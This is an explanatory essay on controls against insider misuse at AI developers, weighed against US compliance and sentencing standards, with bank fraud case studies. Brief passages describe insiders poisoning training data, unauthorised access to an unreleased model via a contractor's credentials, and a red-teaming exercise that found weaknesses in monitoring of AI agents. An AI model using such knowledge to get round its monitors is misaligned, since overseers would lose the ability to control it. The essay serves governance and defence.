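# Controls against insider misuse at AI developers, judged by corporate compliance standards

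## What insiders at an AI developer can reach and misuse

Companies that train large AI models give their staff access that no customer gets. Customers send requests through an app or a programming interface, and the company decides which requests the model will answer. Engineers, researchers, testers and support staff work on the underlying systems to train the models, look for faults in them and keep the service running. An insider is an employee, contractor or intern with authorised access to a company's systems, premises or information. Insider misuse is the use of that access for a purpose the company has not authorised.

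Unlike a hacker, an insider already has access to the developer's systems, and much of what a dishonest one does (opening a file, running a query, starting a training job) is also what honest colleagues do all day. Some insiders may act for outsiders, such as a foreign government or criminal group that has recruited or coerced them. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, list personal grievances and misguided ideology as motives alongside espionage, and they doubt that even first-rate vetting can catch every foreign agent.

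### Weights, unreleased models and internal tools

A trained model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, and a program that runs them. Training adjusts the weights, which determine how the model behaves. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars, and the weights are the result of that spending. Anyone with a copy of them can run the model. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) quotes researchers at RAND, a US research organisation, who judged that in some cases a thief could use the full model for a tiny fraction of what it cost to train. A large model still needs costly hardware and people who know how to operate it.

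The company also cannot switch off a copied model or see how it is used. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) points out that many of the usual safeguards are refusals trained into the weights, which anyone who holds the weights can train away. Other safeguards are separate filters on the model's inputs and outputs, and a copy of the weights alone does not include them.

Few staff need a model's weights. The engineers who train the model or run it on the company's servers do, but most others only need to send it requests. Delaney and colleagues separate three levels of access that a company should count and control: sending requests to a model, training it further, and handling its weights, including those of retired models, which may still be very capable.

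An unreleased model is one that staff can use but that the public can't use yet or never will. Researchers need access to build it, and safety testers need access to find its dangers before release. An unfiltered model, which developers call "helpful-only", lacks the refusals and filters of the public version. Testers need one because when a model refuses a question about viruses, they can't tell how well it could have answered. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, ran a trial in which people planned virology work with an unfiltered version of its Mythos Preview model, and compared them with people who had an older model or no model. Anthropic also used an unfiltered version of a later model, Mythos 5.1, to measure how well it could run an online influence campaign.

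Internal tools are the other systems that only staff can use: code repositories, deployment systems that push changes to the live product, search across company documents, and production prompts, which are standing instructions the company places before each customer's message. Almost everyone at the company needs document search, but far fewer people have a reason to change a production prompt, where a short edit can alter what millions of users see.

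The best model inside a company is often stronger than anything it sells, because testing comes before release. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before launch. An outside evaluator had GPT-5 for three weeks before launch, and staff may have had it for longer. Delaney and colleagues expect the gap to widen if, to avoid helping competitors, companies start withholding models that speed up AI research. Internal models are also less restricted, because testers need the filters off and a model that helps with research needs access to the company's code and computing hardware. Outsiders examine these models less than released ones.

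### The six weeks before the Mythos announcement

Anthropic made an early version of Claude Mythos Preview available to its staff on 24 February 2026, after a 24-hour review of the model, and announced it to the public on 7 April. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) described it as the company's most capable frontier model to date. Anthropic gave access to a small set of cybersecurity partners and said it did not plan a general release, because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers on its own. For the six weeks before the announcement, staff could use a model that the company considered too dangerous for the general public. Delaney and colleagues, who use the case as their leading example, describe an opportunity for misuse but report no misuse by staff in that time.

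It is hard to say how many people had that opportunity. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that the model was "widely used internally" in the later stages of its development, and cites an average fourfold productivity gain among Anthropic staff who used it. A gain of that size gives a company a strong reason to give a new model to as many employees as possible, and every extra user makes misuse harder to rule out. Charnock and colleagues want developers to disclose roughly how many employees can use such models and how senior they are.

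According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026), a handful of people in a private online forum gained access to Mythos on the day of the announcement and kept using it. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that they used the credentials of a forum member who worked for a contractor that did evaluation work for Anthropic, and that they had not used the model for cybersecurity purposes. Fortune (2026) gave that person's membership of the group as only part of the explanation. The account rests on one unnamed person, backed by documents, screenshots and a live demonstration. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a vendor's systems and saw no sign that its own were affected. If the reports are right, this was insider misuse by someone Anthropic may never have interviewed or trained.

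### Four kinds of misuse

Theft is the most familiar kind of misuse. An engineer about to join a competitor might copy training code, design documents or, in the worst case, model weights to a personal account. Research secrets are easier to take than weights, since a few pages of notes can hold an idea that took a team a year to find. Theft is also the only kind of misuse that requires taking something out of the company, so the company can look for it where material leaves its systems or premises.

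An insider can misuse a model without copying it. A tester with a legitimate account on an unfiltered model might ask it for help breaking into a hospital's network. Delaney and colleagues argue that the danger here depends on how much the internal model adds to what anyone can already get from a public one. That seems like the right measure, but a company that finds little extra danger has to repeat the comparison for each new internal model.

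Insiders can also sabotage a model, which means altering it in any way without authorisation. They might rewrite a chatbot's production prompt to push a political opinion, or add bad examples to the data that will train the next model. The prompt edit may be discovered within hours because users see the result. Corrupted training data is far more troublesome. Delaney and colleagues warn that such changes may be difficult to detect and could build up over successive generations of models, since each generation helps to produce the data and tests for the next.

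The last kind is reading confidential data without a work reason. For example, a support engineer who can open customers' conversations to fix faults might look up those of a former partner. Delaney and colleagues leave this out because they are concerned with catastrophes, but it is still serious for a company that holds the private conversations of very many people. It is also hard to police, because an improper lookup can be the same query that an engineer would run for a legitimate reason.

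### The basic controls

Least privilege is the rule that each person gets only the access their job requires. A tester who sends requests to an unfiltered model does not need its weights, and an engineer who maintains the billing system needs neither the weights nor access to the unfiltered model. People tend to keep old permissions when they change teams, so the rule only works if somebody regularly removes them.

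Two-person approval requires a second authorised person to agree before anyone can take a sensitive action, such as copying weights to a new machine. A thief then needs an accomplice or a careless colleague. A careless colleague is more likely, especially where one person approves dozens of requests a day.

Logs record who did what on a system, and when. They don't block misuse, though they may deter someone who knows about them, and without them an investigator has little to go on. Alerts automatically flag unusual log entries, such as an account suddenly downloading a hundred times its usual volume. If the company sets the alert threshold too low, reviewers get more false alarms than they can handle, but a threshold that is too high misses someone who steals data gradually.

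Escalation means passing an alert or concern to someone with the authority and independence to act on it. Independence matters because the first person to hear of a problem is often the suspect's manager, who may have a deadline that depends on the suspect's work.

These controls work better against some of the four kinds of misuse than others. Limits on copying help considerably against theft, but they do nothing about a tester who misuses a model without copying it. To guard against snooping, a company depends mostly on logs and on someone reading them. For now, some insiders may be able to get around all of these controls. Delaney and colleagues cite Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, which excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats the company's security standard was then meant to stop.

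### Compliance programs, real and on paper

A compliance program is the set of policies, people, monitoring, reporting channels and discipline that a company uses to prevent and detect wrongdoing. Banks have run such programs for decades, and the US Justice Department publishes the questions its prosecutors ask about them. The controls above are only part of such a program. Whether they work depends on who reads the alerts, whether that person can stop a senior researcher, and what happens to an employee who breaks the rules.

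A paper program exists in documents but does not work in practice. For example, the policy might require two approvals, but the second approver clicks "yes" without looking, or alerts might go to the mailbox of someone who has left the company. An auditor who reads only the policy will find nothing wrong, and the company's directors may believe that they are protected. Delaney and colleagues, writing about safeguards against misbehaving models, say that a breach of measures that looked adequate on paper should lower confidence in paper assurances generally. This surely applies to safeguards against people as well.

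Trying to beat the controls gives better evidence. Charnock and colleagues describe how David Rein of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses. Those systems monitor AI agents, not employees, but reading the documents probably would not have revealed the same weaknesses.

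Outsiders can seldom run such a test. Delaney and colleagues advise companies to describe their insider controls to regulators in a confidential annex, because a public description would help a malicious employee get around them. The advice is sensible, but it leaves the public unable to tell a working program from one that exists only on paper until something goes wrong.

### The public record on weight theft

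Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, but they noted other break-ins at leading AI companies, including one of Microsoft's email systems. They also found that protection varied considerably. Some developers had committed to securing weights against criminal groups and insiders, while others had made no public security commitment.

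Two intrusions in October 2026 at Fireworks AI, a US company that runs and trains models for other businesses, qualify that finding. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, reported that a financially motivated criminal group was behind the first, which the company discovered on 6 October. In the second, attackers went through a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research machines. Greig says that what they reached included datasets and "other AI-related data". Two reports in Chinese, 林 (2026), *警惕AI資安風險*, and 杨 (2026), *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*, add that the company's updated notice of 9 November listed model weights belonging to some customers. 林 calls the weights incomplete and 杨 calls them unfinished, so it is unclear whether the attackers got part of a file or a model still in training.

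Public confirmation of unauthorised access to private weights now seems to exist, but the Fireworks attackers were outsiders, the weights belonged to customers, and neither report describes a complete model. There appears to be no confirmed public case of an insider taking the full weights of a leading developer's model.

That offers little reassurance. A thief who copies a file leaves the original in place, so a company with poor logs may never learn of the loss, and a company that does learn of it has commercial reasons to keep quiet. The public record is fuller on stolen research secrets and altered models, where court cases and the companies' own statements have revealed details.

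## The test prosecutors apply to a compliance program

When US prosecutors decide whether to charge a company over a crime by its staff, they consider its compliance program, among other factors. A good program can spare the company charges, reduce its fine, or keep it from being placed under an outside monitor. The Department of Justice's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2024; "the evaluation guidance") sets out the questions prosecutors ask. The September 2024 text is the fifth version, according to *Key Insights from DOJ's September 2024 Update* (Jestin, Bitkower and colleagues, 2024).

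Prosecutors mainly ask whether the program is well designed, whether it has the resources and authority to function, and whether it works in practice. Each of these questions includes dozens of narrower ones, which prosecutors adapt to the company's size, industry and risks. They judge the program both as it stood at the time of the offence and as it stands when they decide on charges. A company gets credit for rebuilding its controls after the offence, but it can't claim that the new controls were in place at the time.

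### Is the program well designed?

Prosecutors start with risk assessment. They ask which kinds of misconduct are most likely in the company's line of business, how the company worked that out, and whether it puts the most effort into the worst risks. An AI developer that trains everyone on gifts to foreign officials but has never listed who can copy its model weights would do badly here. Prosecutors also ask whether the company reviews its risks using live operational data or only a "snapshot". Live data matters at an AI developer because each new internal model changes what an employee could use their account to do.

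Nicole Argentieri, then head of the department's Criminal Division, announced the questions about AI in a September 2024 speech, which appears in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *DOJ Announces Revisions to Corporate Compliance Guidance*. Prosecutors now ask how a company limits "deliberate or reckless misuse of technologies, including by company insiders", and whether its controls keep a technology to its intended purposes. The department seems to have had companies that use AI in mind, but the wording also fits the staff of a company that builds it. A tester who asks an unfiltered model for help with a break-in is an insider deliberately misusing a technology. To answer prosecutors, the developer would have to show what testers may use the model for and how it checks what they do with it.

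Prosecutors ask whether "gatekeepers", meaning people who approve or certify things, know what misconduct to look for and when to escalate. At an AI developer, this question applies to the second person in a two-person approval. An engineer who approves transfers of weights without knowing what a suspicious transfer looks like adds very little protection.

Prosecutors apply similar scrutiny to contractors. They ask whether the company had a business reason for using a third party, whether it kept monitoring that party after signing the contract, and whether it ever used its right to audit. They ask these questions to uncover incidents like the reported access to Mythos through a contractor's credentials.

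A well-designed program also needs a channel through which staff can report misconduct anonymously or in confidence. Prosecutors ask whether employees know about the channel, whether they feel comfortable using it, and whether the company has ever tracked a report from start to finish. In 2024 the department added questions about whistleblowers. Prosecutors now ask whether the company has a policy against retaliation, whether it trains staff on whistleblower protection laws and government whistleblower programs, and whether employees who took part in misconduct but reported it are treated differently from those who kept quiet. They also ask whether the company does anything that tends to discourage reports. That question bears on confidentiality agreements, which were already in dispute at OpenAI when the department added it.

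Prosecutors ask who decides which complaints deserve an investigation, who picks the investigator, and how the company keeps the inquiry independent. They also look at how long investigations take. At an AI developer, the people best able to interpret a strange training job may be the suspect's teammates, so an inquiry could be difficult to keep independent without engineers from elsewhere in the company.

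### Does it have the resources and authority to function?

The department tells prosecutors to look for a "paper program". They compare the compliance staff with other departments in rank, pay and access to decision-makers. They ask whether compliance staff can go directly to the board, and whether management has refused their requests for money and why. They also ask for examples of deals that the company stopped or changed because compliance staff objected. At an AI developer, the equivalent would be a model launch or a wider internal release that security staff delayed. If they have never delayed one, either the company has been unusually careful or management ignores their objections.

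Access to data was another 2024 theme. Compliance staff should be able to get the records that would reveal misconduct quickly enough to act on them. At an AI developer, those records include logs of model use, file transfers and permission changes. The engineers who run these logs may be the same people the logs are supposed to be used to monitor.

When a company uses software to search its data for misconduct, prosecutors ask how it measures the software's precision and recall. Precision is the share of alerts that point to real misconduct. Recall is the share of real cases that set off an alert, and it is much harder to measure because a company can't count the cases it never noticed. The company can estimate recall by staging a few thefts and checking how many set off an alert.

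Prosecutors also look for an imbalance between the technology a company uses to pursue business and the technology it uses to detect risk. An AI developer could fare poorly here, because it may spend billions of dollars on computing hardware while a handful of analysts review its insider alerts.

Prosecutors also examine discipline and pay. They ask whether the company punishes similar misconduct similarly at every rank, and whether it tells staff, without naming anyone, what happened to those who broke the rules. They ask whether it holds back part of people's pay until it can assess their conduct, whether it can reclaim bonuses, and whether it has ever done so. They also ask whether staff can meet their commercial targets without breaking the rules, and Wells Fargo's program failed on this point. Consistency is hard for an AI developer when the offender is a star researcher whom competitors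 would hire the next day. A company that ignores that researcher's shortcuts but dismisses a contractor for the same thing fails the consistency test, whatever its code of conduct requires.

### Does it work in practice?

The department accepts that no program can stop every crime by every employee, so misconduct alone doesn't prove that a program failed. If the company caught the misconduct itself, early enough to repair the damage and report it, the department tells prosecutors to treat that as strong evidence that the program was working. Prosecutors therefore ask how the misconduct was discovered. The company gets credit if an alert led to an investigation within a day, but not if it first heard about the misconduct from a journalist.

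Prosecutors also ask whether internal auditors examined the area where the misconduct happened before it occurred, what they found, and whether management acted on it. They ask whether earlier complaints or audit reports should have revealed the problem, and why the company missed them. It is hard for a company to answer these questions with documents written afterwards, because audit reports and complaints are dated.

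After an incident, prosecutors expect a root cause analysis, an account of who committed the misconduct and why it was possible. Suppose an engineer copied source code using a permission left over from a previous role. Dismissing the engineer would deal with only one person, because the root cause is that nobody removes old permissions. The remedy is to remove everyone's old permissions. Prosecutors also ask whether the company held managers accountable for misconduct that happened under their supervision.

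Part of the guidance covers personal phones and messaging apps, including apps that delete messages automatically. Prosecutors ask what the company allows, whether it can preserve business messages, and whether it has ever disciplined someone who refused to hand them over. An investigator would need those messages to find out whether an engineer negotiated with a competitor before leaving.

### Policy changes in 2025 and 2026

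The September 2024 guidance was still in use in 2026, as Mondaq's *Despite Reduced Enforcement Strong Compliance Programs Remain Essential* confirms. Related policies have changed more. In May 2025 the Criminal Division revised its leniency policy for companies that report their own crimes. On 10 March 2026 the department issued its first such policy for all corporate criminal cases except antitrust, according to DLA Piper's *DOJ announces its first Department-wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* (2026). Companies still have to analyse root causes, run a compliance program suited to their risks, discipline those responsible and keep business records, according to Paul, Weiss' *DOJ Releases First-Ever Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy*.

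Under an October 2026 memo, prosecutors in the Justice Department's new Fraud Division must follow the department-wide policies. Appel (2026) reports in *Whistleblower program coming to DOJ's fraud division, McDonald says in memo* that the division also plans to create a whistleblower program to attract substantial tips about business fraud. If a company ignores an internal report, the employee is therefore more likely to take it to the government.

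The change most relevant to AI developers came on 3 December 2026, when the Department of Justice (2026) announced guidance for judging compliance programs at companies that develop, deploy or use "super intelligence", its term for advanced AI (Compliance Week, *DOJ guidance sets the bar for what prosecutors expect*, 2026). The nine-page memo creates no new legal obligations (Smalley, *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI*, 2026). Companies should be ready to tell prosecutors what their AI may do, what tools they use to track risks, and how management learns of incidents and responds. The memo also refers to a September 2026 accord in which six AI companies made voluntary commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight.

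Most of what Smalley reports concerns the conduct of AI systems, so the older guidance remains more useful on human insiders. According to both, prosecutors may credit a program that failed to prevent misconduct if it focused on the right risks, but they will not accept technical permissions or an instruction to obey the law as proof that the program works.

### The credit in the Sentencing Guidelines

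Prosecutors use the evaluation guidance to decide what to do with a company. If the company is convicted, a judge calculates the fine using the Sentencing Guidelines, written by an independent commission within the judicial branch. The chapter on organisations took effect in 1991, and in 2004 the commission gave the definition of an effective program its own section, 8B2.1.

Under that section, in the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Guidelines Manual* (2025), an organisation must exercise due diligence to prevent and detect crime, and must promote a culture of ethical conduct and obedience to the law. At a minimum, it must do seven things:

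1. Set standards and procedures to prevent and detect crime.
2. Have a board that understands and oversees the program, a senior executive responsible for it, and people who run it day to day with enough resources, authority and access to the board.
3. Make reasonable efforts to keep people with a known history of illegal or similar misconduct out of positions of substantial authority.
4. Train staff and directors.
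5. Monitor and audit, evaluate the program periodically, and offer a way to report suspected crimes without fear of retaliation.
6. Enforce the program consistently through incentives and discipline.
7. Respond to any crime it detects and act to prevent another like it.

It must also reassess its risks periodically and adjust each of the seven accordingly.

The fine starts from a base amount, generally the largest of the company's gain from the offence, the loss it caused, and a sum from a table of offence levels. The judge then calculates a culpability score, which starts at 5 for every organisation. The score rises if senior people took part in the crime or tolerated it, or if the company has offended before, violated a court order or obstructed justice. It falls by 3 for an effective program, and by up to 5 for reporting the offence, cooperating and accepting responsibility. The judge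 multiplies the base amount by the minimum and maximum multipliers for that score to get the range of the fine.

The table takes a base of $10 million.

| Company | Score | Multipliers | Range of fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustments | 5 | 1.0 to 2.0 | $10 million to $20 million |
| Effective program | 5 − 3 = 2 | 0.4 to 0.8 | $4 million to $8 million |
| No program credit, but full credit for reporting | 5 − 5 = 0 | 0.05 to 0.2 | $0.5 million to $2 million |
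| 5,000 or more employees, top executive took part | 5 + 5 = 10 | 2.0 to 4.0 | $20 million to $40 million |

The program credit cuts the fine by 60%, and prompt reporting cuts it by far more. Every score of 0 or below has the same multipliers, so a company that starts with a score of 5 and earns both credits pays no less than one that earns only the reporting credit. But a company can't report an offence it hasn't found, so much of a program's financial value probably comes from finding the offence before the government does.

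A company loses the program credit if it learns of the offence and unreasonably delays reporting it. It usually also loses the credit if any of these people took part in the offence, condoned it or deliberately ignored it: a top executive, a senior manager of the unit where it took place, if that unit has 200 or more employees, or someone responsible for the compliance program. If the person involved was a less senior manager with substantial authority, the judge presumes that the program was ineffective, but the company may try to prove otherwise.

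Since 2010, the rules about managers have had an exception. The company can keep the credit if its compliance staff report directly to the board, the program found the offence before outsiders did or were likely to, the company promptly told the authorities, and no one who runs the program was involved. An AI developer whose head of security reports only to the head of research might fail the first condition.

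Grilli, Maass and Ray (2022) found in *The Organizational Sentencing Guidelines* that judges gave credit for a compliance program to only 11 of the 4,946 organisations sentenced between the 1992 and 2021 fiscal years. The figure is a poor measure of how many good programs exist, because prosecutors who are impressed by a program may never bring the case, as happened with Morgan Stanley.

### Morgan Stanley and Garth Peterson

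Garth Peterson was a managing director in Morgan Stanley's real estate business in China. In April 2012 he pleaded guilty to conspiring to evade the accounting controls that the bank had to maintain under the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, the US law against bribing foreign officials.

Peterson was friends with the chairman of Yongye, a state-owned company in Shanghai. He encouraged the bank to sell Yongye a stake in a Shanghai building, and in 2006 the bank sold the stake for less than its market value. The buyer was actually a shell company that belonged to Peterson, a Chinese official and a Canadian lawyer, who made an immediate paper profit of more than $2.5 million. The US Securities and Exchange Commission also accused Peterson of arranging at least $1.8 million in payments to himself and the official, disguised as finder's fees. A court sentenced Peterson to nine months in prison.

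The Department of Justice's *Former Morgan Stanley Managing Director Pleads Guilty* explains why prosecutors declined to charge the bank. Between 2002 and 2008, Morgan Stanley held 54 anti-corruption trainings for groups of staff in Asia. It trained Peterson, the managing director, seven times and reminded him at least 35 times to comply with the law. Compliance staff monitored transactions, audited employees and business units at random, and tested for illicit payments. The bank checked new business partners and restricted payments to them. It also self-reported the case and cooperated with the investigation.

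Thomas Fox, a lawyer in Houston, told Compliance Week that the department had never before declined to pursue a company whose employee had violated that law. A commentary on JD Supra argued that few other companies could use the precedent, because it depended on a lone rogue employee and a "blizzard" of reminders.

The counts are weaker evidence than they look. Thirty-five reminders over seven years is five a year, and they did not stop Peterson. They do show that he knew the rules, which supports blaming him rather than the bank. The monitoring and random audits are better evidence of a working program, but the misconduct still went on from at least 2004 to 2007. According to the SEC (2012), Peterson wrote to several colleagues that the bank owed Yongye a favour. A reviewer checking those emails for signs of bribery might have questioned the favour.

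For an AI developer, the closest equivalent would be an engineer who signed every policy, completed every course, and then copied the code. The signatures would help the company discipline or sue the engineer, but they wouldn't show that the company could have caught the copying.

### When the company is the victim

A US company can be criminally liable for the act of even a junior employee if the employee acted within the scope of the job and at least partly to benefit the company. The Supreme Court upheld this kind of liability in 1909, in a case about a New York railway's illegal rebates to sugar shippers. The company is usually not liable if the employee acted only for personal gain or for an outsider. In *Standard Oil Company of Texas v. United States* (1962), an appeals court reversed the company's convictions because the employees had falsified records to benefit someone else.

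According to the SEC, Peterson bribed the official to win business for Morgan Stanley and also cheated the bank's funds for personal profit. The bank could have faced charges over the bribery, so its compliance program mattered. If he had only stolen from the funds, prosecutors would have had little reason to examine the program.

Most insider misuse at an AI developer does not benefit the employer, as when an engineer takes training code to a competitor or a support worker reads a former partner's conversations. Prosecutors will charge the engineer and treat the developer as the victim, and they may never ask why the engineer could download so much. But if the engineer uses the stolen code to speed up work at the competitor, the competitor benefits and may then have to show prosecutors what it did to keep stolen secrets out. A developer could likewise be liable if its own staff illegally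 used customers' private data to improve a model.

The three questions remain useful even where no prosecutor will ask them. Who gained from the misuse doesn't affect whether a compliance officer can see the logs or whether anyone has tested the alerts. A board or a regulator can ask a developer the same questions before anything goes wrong, and a victim can ask them afterwards to find out why the developer's controls failed.

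The standard does need to be stricter, but only for theft of model weights. Prosecutors can forgive a program that fails to prevent an offence but detects it soon afterwards, because a company can usually repay money and cancel a corrupt contract. An AI developer can't recall a stolen copy of its weights, so a control that detects the theft the next morning has failed, even if the investigation that follows is excellent.

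### The charge of cosmetic compliance

Kimberly Krawiec, a law professor, made the best-known case against such tests in *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (2003). Krawiec reviewed the research and found little evidence that internal compliance structures reduce misconduct. Companies can cheaply copy the outward signs of a good program, and courts and regulators struggle to tell these copies from effective programs. If the law reduces penalties for companies that have a program, companies will pay for the outward signs alone, and the law may deter less misconduct than it would without the reduced penalties.

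Hui Chen, the Justice Department's former compliance expert, helped write the first version of the evaluation guidance. In *Why Compliance Programs Fail* (2018), she and Eugene Soltes argue that companies measure the wrong things. A company may report that 98% of staff completed a course, but this shows only that they clicked through it, not that they learned anything or behaved differently. Chen and Soltes think better measurement can fix this, whereas Krawiec doubts that outsiders can tell good programs from bad ones.

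The department could reply that its questions have moved in the direction Chen and Soltes wanted. Prosecutors now ask whether a company tests its hotline, how accurate its monitoring software is, and how it measures whether training changed behaviour. Answering any of these requires evidence that a company can't easily produce by writing another policy.

Grilli and colleagues' statistical defence is less persuasive. They found that 89.6% of the organisations sentenced over three decades had no compliance program, and suggest that the lack of one may contribute to prosecution. But 70.4% of those organisations had fewer than 50 employees, and small firms seldom have formal programs whether or not they break the law. Without a comparison group of unconvicted firms, the figure can't show that programs prevent crime.

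Krawiec's objection still partly holds, since prosecutors see a program only after something has gone wrong, and much of what they see comes from the company and its lawyers. The Morgan Stanley announcement, which counted courses and reminders, resembles what Chen and Soltes later criticised. To get better evidence, an AI developer could have a trusted employee try to copy a harmless file disguised as model weights, without warning the people who watch the alerts. It could then record how far the file got and how long it took anyone to respond.

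## Société Générale: alerts raised and closed without checking

In January 2008 the French bank Société Générale lost about 4.9 billion euros on unauthorised trades by Jérôme Kerviel, a junior trader. Control staff had noticed anomalies in his trades dozens of times since mid-2006. They usually asked him for an explanation, accepted it and closed the query.

The fullest account is Société Générale's *Mission Green* (2008), a report by the bank's internal inspectors. The bank had reasons to blame the trader, but the Commission bancaire, then France's banking supervisor, ran its own inquiry and criticized the controls more harshly. Its decision appears in the *Bulletin officiel du CECEI et de la Commission bancaire* (2008). The accounting firm PwC (2008) also reviewed the controls, but it worked from the inspectors' findings, so its review adds analysis but little independent evidence.

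### How the positions grew

Kerviel joined the bank in 2000 in the middle office, which records and checks traders' transactions. He later became a trader on the Delta One Listed Products desk. His job was to sell a kind of stock option to clients and hedge the bank's risk. The desk's net exposure to the market could not exceed 125 million euros. He used the bank's money to bet on whether share prices would rise or fall. To hide the bets, he entered fictitious trades that seemed to offset them, then cancelled those trades before anyone was due to check them. He also forged seven emails to support the answers he gave when questioned.

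Kerviel's first sizeable bet, in July 2005, was about 10 million euros on shares in the insurer Allianz. His manager noticed it and reprimanded him informally, but missed the fictitious trades that hid it. The manager resigned in January 2007. The bank did not replace him until April, and in March Kerviel himself signed off the earnings of his main trading account. He had bet 5.5 billion euros on stock indices by the end of March, and 28 billion by the end of June.

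He ended 2007 with a hidden profit of about 1.5 billion euros. Between 2 and 18 January 2008 he bet 49 billion on rising markets, more than the bank's equity of about 31 billion. The bank discovered the position that weekend and sold it over three days in a falling market. It lost 6.4 billion on the sale, or 4.9 billion after subtracting the earlier profit.

The inspectors found no sign that Kerviel had taken money for himself. His bonus is a more likely motive, since part of his official earnings came from the hidden bets. According to Société Générale's *Progress report of the Special Committee of the Board of Directors* (2008), he received a bonus of 60,000 euros for 2006, asked for 600,000 for 2007 and obtained 300,000.

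### The 74 alerts

The inspectors found 74 alerts, counting as an alert any email exchange in which control staff discussed an anomaly in Kerviel's trades. Press reports such as *SocGen Pounded on Losses and Revelations* (2008) gave the figure as 75, from an interim report that included one alert the final report left out. Of the 74, 39 were directly linked to the fraud, 25 were indirectly linked and 10 had no established link.

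The table groups them by the check that produced them. The back office settles trades and makes payments.

| Check | Alerts | Directly linked | What staff had to do | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle office: mismatches between trading and settlement systems | 10 | 9 | Clear the mismatch | Staff took Kerviel's word and did not tell superiors |
| Middle office and finance: monthly gaps between traders' figures and the accounts | 13 | 12 | Explain the gap | Staff accepted even improbable corrections; managers did not react when told |
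| Middle office: details of trades as entered | 6 | 3 | Correct the entry | Staff took Kerviel's word and did not tell superiors |
| Back office: settlement, and matching with brokers and a subsidiary | 4 | 4 | Resolve the discrepancy | Staff relied on assurances, often from the middle office |
| Finance: trades between companies in the group | 5 | 5 | Ask the operations division for a reason | Staff accepted that someone had entered the wrong counterparty |
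| Finance: large swings in account balances | 7 | 0 | Confirm that internal data explained the balance | Staff looked no further |
| Risk division: market-risk limits | 25 | 2 | Notify the trader and his managers, and see the figure return to normal | Staff blamed recurring recording errors |
| Risk division and trading support: exposure to one counterparty | 2 | 2 | Pass on the alert and investigate it | The support team did not try to understand the answer |
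| Operations: brokers' commissions | 1 | 1 | Compare the fees with the invoices | Staff did not report the surprising amount |
| Finance: capital the bank must hold | 1 | 1 | Calculate the requirement | The query exposed the fraud |

Kerviel prompted the alert about commissions by asking why his account showed 1.2 million euros in fees. The fees were high at least partly because of his hidden trades.

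Some alerts involved very large sums. In July 2007 the middle office questioned a trade with a nominal value of 7 billion euros and a fictitious counterparty. Others concerned a missing broker's name or a trade due to mature on a Saturday. Someone who received one of these minor alerts had little reason to suspect a fraud that could threaten the bank.

### Why his explanations were enough

The inspectors found only three cases in which control staff failed to follow their procedures. Those procedures required staff to clear anomalies. When someone queried a trade, Kerviel cancelled or changed it, which removed the mismatch and let staff close the query. Staff seldom checked whether what he had told them was true, and seldom told their superiors, because no procedure explicitly required either.

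PwC describes this as a confusion between resolving discrepancies and checking that the explanations were accurate. Investigating an alert properly means establishing why the record was wrong, using evidence that does not come from the person under question. The bank's staff mostly reported the discrepancies and then made the records appear correct.

No one was responsible for connecting the alerts either. The control teams were organised by product, so none saw all of a desk's anomalies. The Commission bancaire found that the bank had no way to detect that one trader was causing a large number of anomalies. PwC also found no systematic procedure for combining warning signs and passing them to the right level. Kerviel varied his methods, so he had to face the same person less often.

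Kerviel's answers sometimes reached the control teams through a trading assistant, who belonged to the middle office and was supposed to be a first check on him. In July 2007 the assistant passed on Kerviel's explanation of a discrepancy unchanged, so it seemed to come from outside the trading desk. The inspectors suspected that the assistant was complicit but could not question him, and the Paris appeal court later found that Kerviel alone had devised and carried out the fraud. The Commission bancaire found that the assistants formally reported to the middle office but lacked the necessary independence from traders, a finding that holds whether or not this assistant was complicit.

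Kerviel's managers were best placed to see the pattern. The risk division sent its limit warnings to them as well as to him, and twice in spring 2007 the middle office told more senior managers about accounting anomalies that he had not coherently explained. None of these managers acted. His new direct manager had no trading background and told the inspectors that he trusted his traders to answer questions. The manager checked that the desk's net position stayed within its limit, but the fictitious trades made that position look small. The Commission bancaire criticised the bank for having no limit on gross positions, which count the full size of trades before any offsetting.

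Other signs appeared outside the alert system. Kerviel declared earnings of 43 million euros in 2007, six times the previous year's figure and 59% of his desk's total. The inspectors calculated that his authorised trading for the bank's own account accounted for only about 3 million of the 25 million he attributed to it. He avoided taking holidays, when a colleague covering for him might have noticed something. A manager raised this with him formally four times and accepted his explanations.

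In November 2007 Eurex, the exchange where Kerviel placed many of his bets, sent two letters asking about his trading. One mentioned purchases worth nearly 1.2 billion euros within two hours. Compliance staff obtained his explanation and sent it to his direct manager to verify, but the manager did not react.

### The eight trades that exposed him

The last alerts are the most instructive, because two teams questioned Kerviel about the same eight trades and only one found out that they were fictitious.

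On 7 January 2008 the risk division's daily report showed an exposure to a small broker so large that staff suspected an error. A trading-support employee asked Kerviel about it the next day and later admitted not understanding his reply. A colleague then asked him to correct the problem, and on 9 January he cancelled the trades. The alert disappeared from the next day's report, and both teams treated the problem as solved.

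Finance staff were meanwhile calculating how much capital the bank had to hold. They used data from 8 January, before Kerviel cancelled the trades, and on 15 January they got a figure far higher than they expected. Support staff told them the trades no longer existed. A finance employee who could not follow Kerviel's explanation went to a manager. On 17 January finance staff met Kerviel, who now named a different counterparty, and they later asked him for a signed contract or other formal proof. The next day he sent a forged email. Managers decided to call the bank he had named, and on 19 January they learned the trade did not exist.

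A call on 8 January might have prevented most of the bank's loss. Kerviel said in a statement that his trades did not show an overall loss until the afternoon of 18 January. The Cour de cassation, France's highest court for civil and criminal cases, reproduced the statement in 2014.

### The sanction and the damages

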